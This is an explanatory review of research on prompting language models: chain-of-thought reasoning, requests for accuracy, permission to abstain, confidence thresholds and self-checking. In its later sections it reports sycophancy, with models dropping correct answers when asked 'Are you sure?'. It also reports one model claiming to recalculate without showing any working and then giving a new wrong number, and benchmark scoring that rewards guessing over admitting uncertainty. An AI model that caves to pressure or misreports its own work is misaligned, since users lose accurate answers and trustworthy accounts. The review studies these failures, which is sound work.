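To solve the problem about Courtney, a model must plan to divide 48 by 1.2 and then carry out the division to get 40. A wrong plan, such as taking 20% off 48, gives 38.4 even if the arithmetic is correct.

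To find out which part benefits from written reasoning, Sprague and colleagues compared five ways of answering questions in mathematics and logic:

- a direct answer;
- an ordinary chain of thought;
- a formal plan, such as a short Python program, followed directly by the answer;
- the same kind of plan, which the model then worked through step by step;
- the same kind of plan, which ordinary software then ran.

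On many of the benchmarks, models that wrote a plan and then answered directly got only part of the gain. They needed to work through the steps to do well, especially in mathematics. Using software to run a program the model had written worked even better in most cases, although the researchers marked a mathematics answer wrong whenever the software could not run the program. This fits the explanation that written steps help by storing intermediate results. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a program that solves such problems exactly. Someone with a long calculation would therefore do better with a chatbot that can run code than with a step-by-step phrase.

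### Later tests of the rule

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, still lists arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logic among the tasks on which a chain of thought often helps. It cites papers from 2022 for this, so it adds little new evidence.

*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) contains 769 multiple-choice questions from university courses in quantum science, 719 of which need algebra or numerical calculation. The researchers tested the step-by-step phrase on ten non-reasoning models. Many improved, but generally not by much, even though most of the questions involve calculation. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4.1 were among the models that gained most, while many older and weaker models gained very little. Minami and colleagues conclude that a phrase cannot make up for a lack of basic ability in the subject.

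The comparison may also have hidden some of the benefit. The prompt without the phrase contained only the question and the options, so the models could probably still work through the problem before choosing. In the same study, reasoning models did much worse at the lowest reasoning setting and regained a lot of accuracy one setting higher. So reasoning mattered on these questions even though the phrase added little.

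The same problem can make mathematics appear to gain less than other tasks. Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 and 8.0 on BIG-Bench Hard when they compared the phrase with requested answers, but 16.0 and 16.2 points when they compared it with forced answers. The model's requested answers were long for 79% of MATH-500 questions and 39% of BIG-Bench Hard questions, so the first comparison understated the gain much more in mathematics. The open-weight models' median gain on HotpotQA, a test of combining facts, was only 0.7 points, consistent with the survey of published results.

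### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they reason about them in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks for language models, including some models that also process images. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
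| Judge whether a string of letters follows the same hidden rules as 15 examples | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Pick out a face from five similar ones | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles by trial and error | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Judge whether two statements contradict each other (one of three sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Choose the water level at which two tilted cups would spill at the same angle | 38% | 40% (not significant) |
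| Choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features (easiest version) | 80% | 87% |

On the task with strings of letters, written reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in seven of eight models. The largest difference was 36.3 points, between GPT-4o answering directly and the reasoning model o1-preview on the same 440 problems. Because these are different models, reasoning may not explain the whole difference. People can often recognise such strings without being able to state the rules, and Liu and colleagues suggest that language is poorly suited to describing these patterns.

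The limits of language may also explain the result on faces. The researchers generated all the faces for a problem from the same description of age, hair, eye colour and other features, so describing a face in words could not distinguish it from the others. All six models did worse with reasoning, although one model's drop was not significant.

The vehicle task shows most clearly why written reasoning hurt accuracy. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. After each guess, GPT-4o learned whether it was right. When it answered directly, it usually got all ten labels right by the second or third round. With written reasoning, it relied on the general feature and was still getting about eight right after 15 rounds. When firmly told to match licence plates, it did as well as with direct answers, so it could reason its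 way to the right labels but did not choose that method unless told to.

Models and people differ on the other three tasks. Written reasoning helped GPT-4o spot contradictions, probably because its training data contained a lot of formal logic, which the people in the original experiment had not studied. People had only seconds to read each feature of the apartments, while a model can refer back to the whole list. In the cup task, people did better if they imagined the movement, which the models probably could not do with or without reasoning.

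Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. None of 100,000 random samples from the older results had an average loss in accuracy as large as theirs. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation overstates the certainty because the 50 results come from only six tasks.

Other studies have found losses on tasks where a model must work out a pattern from examples. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* omits these tasks from its list of gains, but *The Curse of CoT* reports that direct answers consistently beat chains of thought on nine sets of such questions, across 16 models. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning can also make models worse at inferring hidden rules in chess, poker, dice games and blackjack.

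### Clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included identifying a diagnosis, extracting details from a record, answering questions and writing summaries. The researchers compared prompts that asked for only the final answer with prompts that asked the model to solve the task step by step.

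Written reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models, and weaker models generally lost more than stronger ones. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points. These scores combine accuracy with other measures, such as how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so a loss of 3.5 points does not mean 3.5 more wrong answers per 100.

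Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes that build up over long reasoning and to reasoning that strays from the record. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from about 5% with the shortest reasoning to about 15% with the longest. Losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical terms in the record. A reviewing model found unsupported statements in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains of thought and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. One mistake a clinical expert noticed was treating a patient's past condition as a current one.

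These are correlations, and difficult records may cause both long reasoning and errors. The format of the replies could also have caused some losses, since the researchers excluded models from one analysis for giving too few valid replies with reasoning. The results for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which lost 2.1 points, also provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because these models reason with either prompt.

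### Following instructions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested whether models followed instructions such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. They used two benchmarks, IFEval, which has 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 more complicated instructions.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered nearly every model's score on IFEval and every model's score on ComplexBench. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 dropped the most on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Strong models lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, fell from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval and from 69.8% to 67.0% on ComplexBench.

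The researchers read the replies and found that reasoning helped with some requirements, such as producing a valid data format or using the letter q six times. But after planning the content, models often broke a simple length limit or added a helpful comment to a reply that was supposed to contain only a quotation. Li and colleagues also found that models gave less weight to the words of the requirements while writing the answer if they had reasoned first, which may partly explain these failures.

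They then trained a small program to decide when a model should reason. It recovered much of the loss, raising Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% the model scored without reasoning. Leaving out the step-by-step phrase usually worked better for prompts made up mainly of rules about format and length.

### Code from small models

The earlier study of ageing prompts found almost no gain from the phrase in code generation. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) found both gains and losses. The paper, presented at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested programming models with and without the comment "Think step by step before implementing" ahead of each problem. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. A base model has learned only to continue text,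 while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests.

| Model size (parameters) | Gain in the base model (points) | Gain in the instruction-tuned model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.4 | −15.2 |
| 7 billion | 16.5 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| 14 billion | 28.7 | 2.4 (not significant) |

The smallest instruction-tuned model fell from 64.6% to 49.4% on one benchmark. It also lost 3.6 points on a second benchmark and 2.6 points on a third, though the loss on the third was not significant. DeepSeek-Coder, a similarly small model from another developer, showed no significant effect, so size alone does not explain the losses.

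One cause was a limit of 512 tokens per reply. With the phrase, the small Qwen model's average reply grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share of replies cut off by the limit rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the cut-off replies passed the tests. About two-thirds of the extra 7.9 points of cut-off replies would otherwise have passed, so the limit accounts for about 5 of the 15.2 points lost. The rest came from worse code in the replies that fit, of which 66.7% passed without the phrase and 52.3% with it. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the model's training taught it to write explanations, which interfered with the code.

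### "Use it for calculation, not for recall"

Reasoning can help newer models recall facts, although the common advice is to use written reasoning for calculation and not for recall. The advice about recall fits Sprague and colleagues' results on earlier models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested newer reasoning models on simple questions, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Turning on built-in reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on questions that asked for the same fact in reverse.

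The gains came mostly from facts the models had already learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that in the models trained to use it well, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not otherwise recall, and far fewer of those the model had apparently not stored.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why writing before answering can help a model recall facts. The extra tokens give it more computing time, whatever their content, and related facts it writes down can lead it to the answer. A model that first writes that Oasis formed in Manchester, for example, can use that fact as a clue when it computes the next words.

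*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions they had to answer from memory and found that longer reasoning did not consistently make them more accurate. With longer reasoning, GPT-5 mini gave more false answers, largely because it tried to answer more of the questions. This is compatible with the other finding if a little reasoning brings most of the benefit, since that study compared reasoning with none and this one compared longer reasoning with shorter.

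Longer reasoning has mixed effects on common sense too. In *BrainBench* (2026), it helped models interpret what people meant in social situations but hurt them on some trick questions whose obvious answer was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that a moderate amount of reasoning worked best for questions about what people believe or intend.

The first half of the rule also has exceptions. Judging whether a string follows a formal grammar is a symbolic task, but it produced some of the largest losses. In that task, the model had to infer the grammar from examples. In the coin and Courtney problems, the question contains everything needed to choose the steps, and the hard part is carrying them out. "Use it when you could write down the steps" is therefore a better rule than "use it for calculation". It also fits the finding that written reasoning mainly helps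 models carry out a plan.

Problems with many dependent steps are hard for any model with a fixed number of layers to answer directly, so the benefit of writing out the steps comes largely from the task. The size of the benefit still depends on the model, as the opposite effects on the two smallest Qwen models show. The advice against using reasoning for recall, however, mostly reflects how models from 2024 and earlier performed. It may still hold for someone who adds a phrase to a non-reasoning model, because the large gains in recall came from built-in reasoning.

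## Asking for accuracy, or for an admission of ignorance

Accuracy requests such as "check the facts", "be accurate" and "do not hallucinate" ask only for a result, whereas a step-by-step phrase asks for a way of working. An accuracy request could help the model find the right answer, or it could make the model abstain on questions it would have got wrong. There is good evidence that prompts can make models abstain, but little evidence that accuracy requests make them answer correctly more often.

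Controlled tests of the exact phrases are hard to find. In the closest experiments, researchers told models they could say "I don't know", told them to answer only when they had evidence, or explained how their answers would be scored. Anthropic tells its customers that letting a model admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures.

### Whether a model can follow the request

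The blog post *Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to* compares "make no mistakes" to a magic spell and concludes that the phrase does nothing. The best argument for this view is that a model writes true and false statements in the same way, by picking probable tokens. Without a document or a search tool, it has no source to check them against.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain mathematically why some false statements are so hard to avoid. They consider a model that has only learned to predict text, before developers train it as an assistant. Writing only true statements is at least as hard for such a model as telling true statements from false ones. Leaving out small corrections, they prove that

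rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling true from false

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the share of false statements is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

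However, the proof applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text, and later training can change that behavior. For example, a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who studies language, at first found it silly to tell a model not to hallucinate, but changed his mind. In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (yoavg, 2024), he argued that a model can follow an instruction if it can do the task and can connect the instruction's words with that ability. Developers can create this connection by training the model on pairs of replies, one better than the other.

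Goldberg presumes that recalling a fact and improvising an answer are different behaviours that rely on different mechanisms inside the model. He cites research that used a small program, called a probe, to infer from a model's internal activity whether a statement was false or a question unanswerable. If a probe can detect this, training could teach the model to act on the same signal when the prompt includes "don't hallucinate".

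Goldberg also suggests that a model could learn to make its choice of words less random. Suppose it gives the correct year a probability of 60% and four wrong years 10% each. If it samples from these probabilities, it will be wrong 40% of the time, but if it always picks the most likely year, it will always be right. This works only if the right answer is already the most likely one, and otherwise the model will make the same mistake more consistently.

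Goldberg's argument shows that the request is reasonable, but not that it works. He thought developers had probably trained strong commercial models on such instructions, but he had no data from the developers.

A signal that researchers can read inside a model may also have no effect on what the model writes. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. Their probe identified the truth with 77% accuracy, but deleting the signal it used restored no correct answers. Deleting the model's internal signal for the false word restored 11 of 25. The model had therefore learned at least some of the facts it got wrong, as Goldberg's argument requires, but the probe's signal did not control its answers.

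The same experiment tested false details planted in a prompt, using 25 facts and five ways of presenting each falsehood. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, as in "Who designed the parliament building in Sydney, Australia's capital?", Minerva accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted only one to four. Davide and Collovà did not test "check the facts" and used only one small model. Still, their result suggests that a user who doubts a detail should ask about it directly.

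### How abstention changes the score

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. When allowed to abstain, it skips 25 questions, 20 of which it would have got wrong.

| | Answers everything | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 25 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 73% |

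The user gets half as many wrong answers and can trust the remaining answers more. But the model is no more knowledgeable, and the user loses five right answers.

The benefit depends on which questions the model skips. If it skipped 25 at random, it would lose about 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted would still be 60%. A test that reports only how often a model abstains cannot distinguish random skipping from useful caution.

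Whether a model should be allowed to abstain also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The model scores 60 − 40L if it answers everything and 55 − 20L if it may abstain. Allowing abstention therefore gives the higher score when L is greater than 0.25, meaning that a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

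Most benchmarks set L to zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train their models to guess. This may explain why they don't simply train models to avoid hallucinations all the time, a question Goldberg left open.

Kalai and colleagues also measured the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, using two OpenAI models.

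| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini gave nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional right one. When given only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The results also show that GPT-5-mini follows instructions about abstaining, at least when told not to abstain.

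### Permission to say "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite instruction on PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about little-known facts. They compared a plain request for an answer with a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had held back a right answer.

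| Model | Questions answered, plain request | Questions answered, with permission | Wrong answers among those given, plain request | Wrong answers among those given, with permission | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29% | 53% | 22% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70% | 44% | 33% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 0.2% | 68% | 12% | 0.6% |

Asking models to admit ignorance cut GPT-5 mini's right answers from about 45 to 23 per 100 questions, and its wrong answers from about 52 to 6. Gemini lost fewer right answers but still made many mistakes. Llama abstained on nearly every question, which made it useless.

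Zong and colleagues then tried a longer prompt. They asked the model to state its confidence and told it that a right answer would score 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. They also listed five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. It kept 81% of its right answers.

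The principles resemble a request for accuracy, so removing them comes close to a controlled test of one. Without them, GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions, and 42% of those answers were wrong. The principles removed about nine wrong answers and three right ones per 100 questions by making the model abstain more selectively. When the researchers included the best guesses, the overall share of wrong answers changed only modestly. They tested the principles only alongside the scores and the stated confidence, so a user who types "always tell the truth" by itself may see a different effect.

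Permission to admit ignorance doesn't always make a model abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, describes a model that gave three wrong dates when asked for a birthday "if you know", though this is only an anecdote.

### Requests to rely on a source

When the prompt includes a document, a model asked to be accurate can check its answer against the text. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The test had 50 questions, most of them with a source text, and only ten were answerable. The others had no answer in the text, came with two sources that contradicted each other, or pressed the model to answer confidently without evidence.

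| Model | Unsupported answers, no instruction | Unsupported answers, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% |

These are large effects, but the test rewarded abstaining. Abstaining was the right response to 40 of the 50 questions, so a model that never answered would have scored 80%. The two newer models also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions without any source text and counted every answer as unsupported, even a true one, so the test measured how well the models obeyed the instruction rather than how accurate they were. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62.

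For long documents, Anthropic gives more specific advice than "be accurate". It recommends asking the model to copy out relevant quotations first and base its answer on them. It also suggests telling the model to use only the documents provided, not its general knowledge. These instructions give the model text to compare its answer with and let the user check the quotations.

Some users name a source without providing it, for example by beginning a question with "According to Wikipedia". The phrase may make a model without a search tool more likely to repeat text it learned from Wikipedia, but the model can also attribute a statement to Wikipedia that never appeared there.

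Medical researchers have concentrated on larger changes than adding a phrase to a prompt. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. They sorted the methods into seven main groups, such as giving the model retrieved documents, having experts review its answers and giving it specialised training. None of the groups consisted of short accuracy requests. Retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50% in the studies that measured it, and expert review by 85% to 95%. Only one sentence in the review mentions instructing models to say "I don't know", and it cites a study of general language models rather than medical ones.

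The figures in the review come from studies with different questions, models and definitions of hallucination, and Basu and Huynh did not combine them statistically. They warn that researchers may have published successes more often than failures. The review therefore cannot establish how a phrase compares with retrieval, but it does show that hospitals have little published evidence for relying on a phrase alone.

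### Stating a confidence threshold

The instruction "Say if you don't know" doesn't specify how sure the model must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t.

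A penalty for wrong answers can express the same rule. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), so a penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 to 75%. With a penalty of 3, even the cautious model in the example above, which was right on 73% of the questions it attempted, would score slightly higher by never answering.

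Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026. The table shows the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

| Model | Question alone | With the 50% threshold stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

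All four models did better when the prompt stated the rule, and in all cases but one they abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

Other experiments found much weaker effects. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 frontier models on GSM8K, GPQA and a set of medical questions. They allowed the models to abstain and told them a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. A penalty of 100 means a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

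The type of question may explain some of the difference. A model may have little sign that it made a mistake while working through a mathematics problem, but an obscure name or date may be easier to recognise as unknown. The form of the rule could matter too, since Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for mistakes. But Kalai and colleagues got similar results with rewards and penalties in a small comparison.

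The effect of asking a model to abstain also depends on the wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested prompts that told models to abstain from multiple-choice questions when their confidence fell below a threshold. The wording used for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. Another model then wrote 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

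*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When forced to answer, these models got 35% to 61% of the questions right, so abstaining often made sense.

| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
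| No rule about abstaining | 4% |
| Rule with a 75% threshold | 20% |
| The same rule, with a request for a short reply | 9% |
| The same rule, stated as penalty points | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Permission to abstain, without a threshold | 55% |
| Rule with a 75% threshold, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." | 91% |

Simple permission worked better than the rule with a number. Asking for a short reply more than halved abstention, perhaps because it left less room to express doubt. The line naming "I abstain" had the largest effect, but the models then answered only about 9% of the questions, although they could have answered many more correctly.

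The confidence threshold itself hardly mattered. When Moon raised it from 50% to 90%, average abstention fell from 24% to 19%, although it should have risen. With the "I abstain" line, abstention stayed between 91% and 93%. A model that abstains at a 50% threshold should also abstain at 90%, but on an average of 13.5% of the questions, the models abstained at a lower threshold and answered at a higher one. Eight other open models, two of them with 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to a higher threshold when the prompt included the "I abstain" line.

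The models' estimates of their own accuracy did contain some information about which answers were right. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, adjusted its estimate using questions with known answers, and let a program apply the threshold. The program kept 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, 71% of the answers it kept were right. The program could therefore use information that the models had failed to use. But the adjustment did not always carry over to a different set of questions, and an ordinary chatbot user has no set of known answers to base it on.

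### Training models to abstain

Goldberg's argument depends on whether training can teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that it can. They trained a small Qwen model on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. Raising the penalty from zero to 10 points reduced the share of wrong replies from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

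The best results required training a separate model for each penalty. A single model trained to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose. Training a model to be cautious in general is therefore easier than training it to adjust its caution to the prompt.

Moon ran into a similar problem when training OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which it had not seen in training, the model answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the model lost almost all of the caution it had learned and answered more than 93%.

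## Asking a model to check its answer

After a checking request, a model either keeps its answer or changes it. A change can repair a mistake or spoil a right answer, so the gain depends on how often each happens. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes it as

gain = (1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the check repairs and H is the share of right answers that it spoils.

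Zhang had Llama 3.1 70B revise its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, from a benchmark called BoolQ. The model corrected 35% of its 349 wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its 2,921 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

By this formula, a check raises accuracy only if A is below R ÷ (R + H). The model in this example started at 89%, above the limit of about 87%, so checking made it less accurate. The more accurate a model is, the higher R must be relative to H for checking to help.

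### "Are you sure?"

The simplest way to ask a model to check its answer is to reply "Are you sure?" The model then answers again with the whole conversation in view. The question adds no information about the problem, but the model may treat it as a hint that its first answer was wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces this tendency to training, because the people who rate replies often prefer agreeable answers to correct ones.

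In an early test, *Are You Sure?* (2023), ten models changed 46% of their answers when challenged, and accuracy dropped by 17% on average. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the challenge up to nine times on mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.6% to 26.8% at its lowest point with "Are you sure?", and from 31.5% to 19.1% with "You are wrong".

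Small models still do badly when their answers are questioned. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with simple expressions of doubt, appeals to authority and emotion, and social pressure. The models abandoned about 42% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 80% accuracy would lose about 31 percentage points. In the Qwen model, a plain "Are you sure?" overturned more right answers than appeals to authority or emotion did.

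Frontier models vary widely in how easily they abandon a correct answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven of them an argument for a wrong option after they had answered an MMLU question correctly. Depending on the model, they switched between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. An argument is a stronger challenge than a bare question, so these figures overstate how often models would switch if asked only "Are you sure?"

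A changed answer can be an improvement. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an earlier test, SycEval, in which models changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied what models do between the challenge and the new answer. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. One set of problems required the model to follow two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether the result passed a threshold.

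Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when the user politely objected. Without an objection, 15% of its replies contained calculations, but for four of the six polite objections, 70% to 91% did. Of the replies with calculations, 85% to 94% ended on the right side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing view, Haiku changed sides in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one reply, it said it was recalculating but showed no calculation and gave a new wrong number.

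The wording of the objection matters too. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on three small open models, a challenge that named an answer raised the share of replies adopting that answer by 14 to 49 percentage points, compared with a challenge that only expressed doubt. Huang and Zhang saw a similar contrast in GPT-5 mini on moral questions. A confident opposing opinion changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than no objection did, while a hedged objection without an opinion changed it less than 5 points more often. A user who wants a real check should therefore avoid suggesting an answer and trust a new answer more if the reply shows the working.

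### Reviewing and revising

A fuller request asks the model to answer, review its answer and then revise it, as in Self-Refine. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models from 2023 with prompts such as "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find."

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
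|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

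Every model was less accurate after checking its answers than before. The GPT-4 and Llama results come from 200 questions each, so a drop of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence on its own, but the largest drops are far too big to be due to chance. On CommonsenseQA, the wrong options are often somewhat relevant to the question, so a model told to look for problems could easily switch to one of them.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure because their programs consulted the answer key. The program stopped when the first answer was right, so the review could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues reproduced this, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing alone would produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed among the remaining ones would correct half of its mistakes in two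 rounds and reach about 88%.

Another reported gain came from a poor original prompt. In a test where models wrote text that had to meet a set of requirements, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt had a clearer explanation of the task than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved that explanation into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

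They also found that the extra computing was better used to generate several separate answers and have a program take the most common one. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K with one answer, 82.5% with three, and 88.2% with nine. When copies of the model debated one another instead, nine answers gave only 83.0%.

Newer models do better when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer, reconsider and answer again. In the SAT puzzles in the table, the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a long formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a lot of trial and error, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. The table also shows results for the multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder version of BIG-Bench Hard, and from Humanity's Last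 Exam, which consists of expert-level questions.

| Model | SAT puzzles | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
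| Gemini 3 Pro (2.5 Pro in the last column) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

Revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases on the SAT puzzles and up to 13% on the other two benchmarks. Reconsidering also gives a model more room to reason, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with two independent attempts, so the check itself may not account for all of the improvement.

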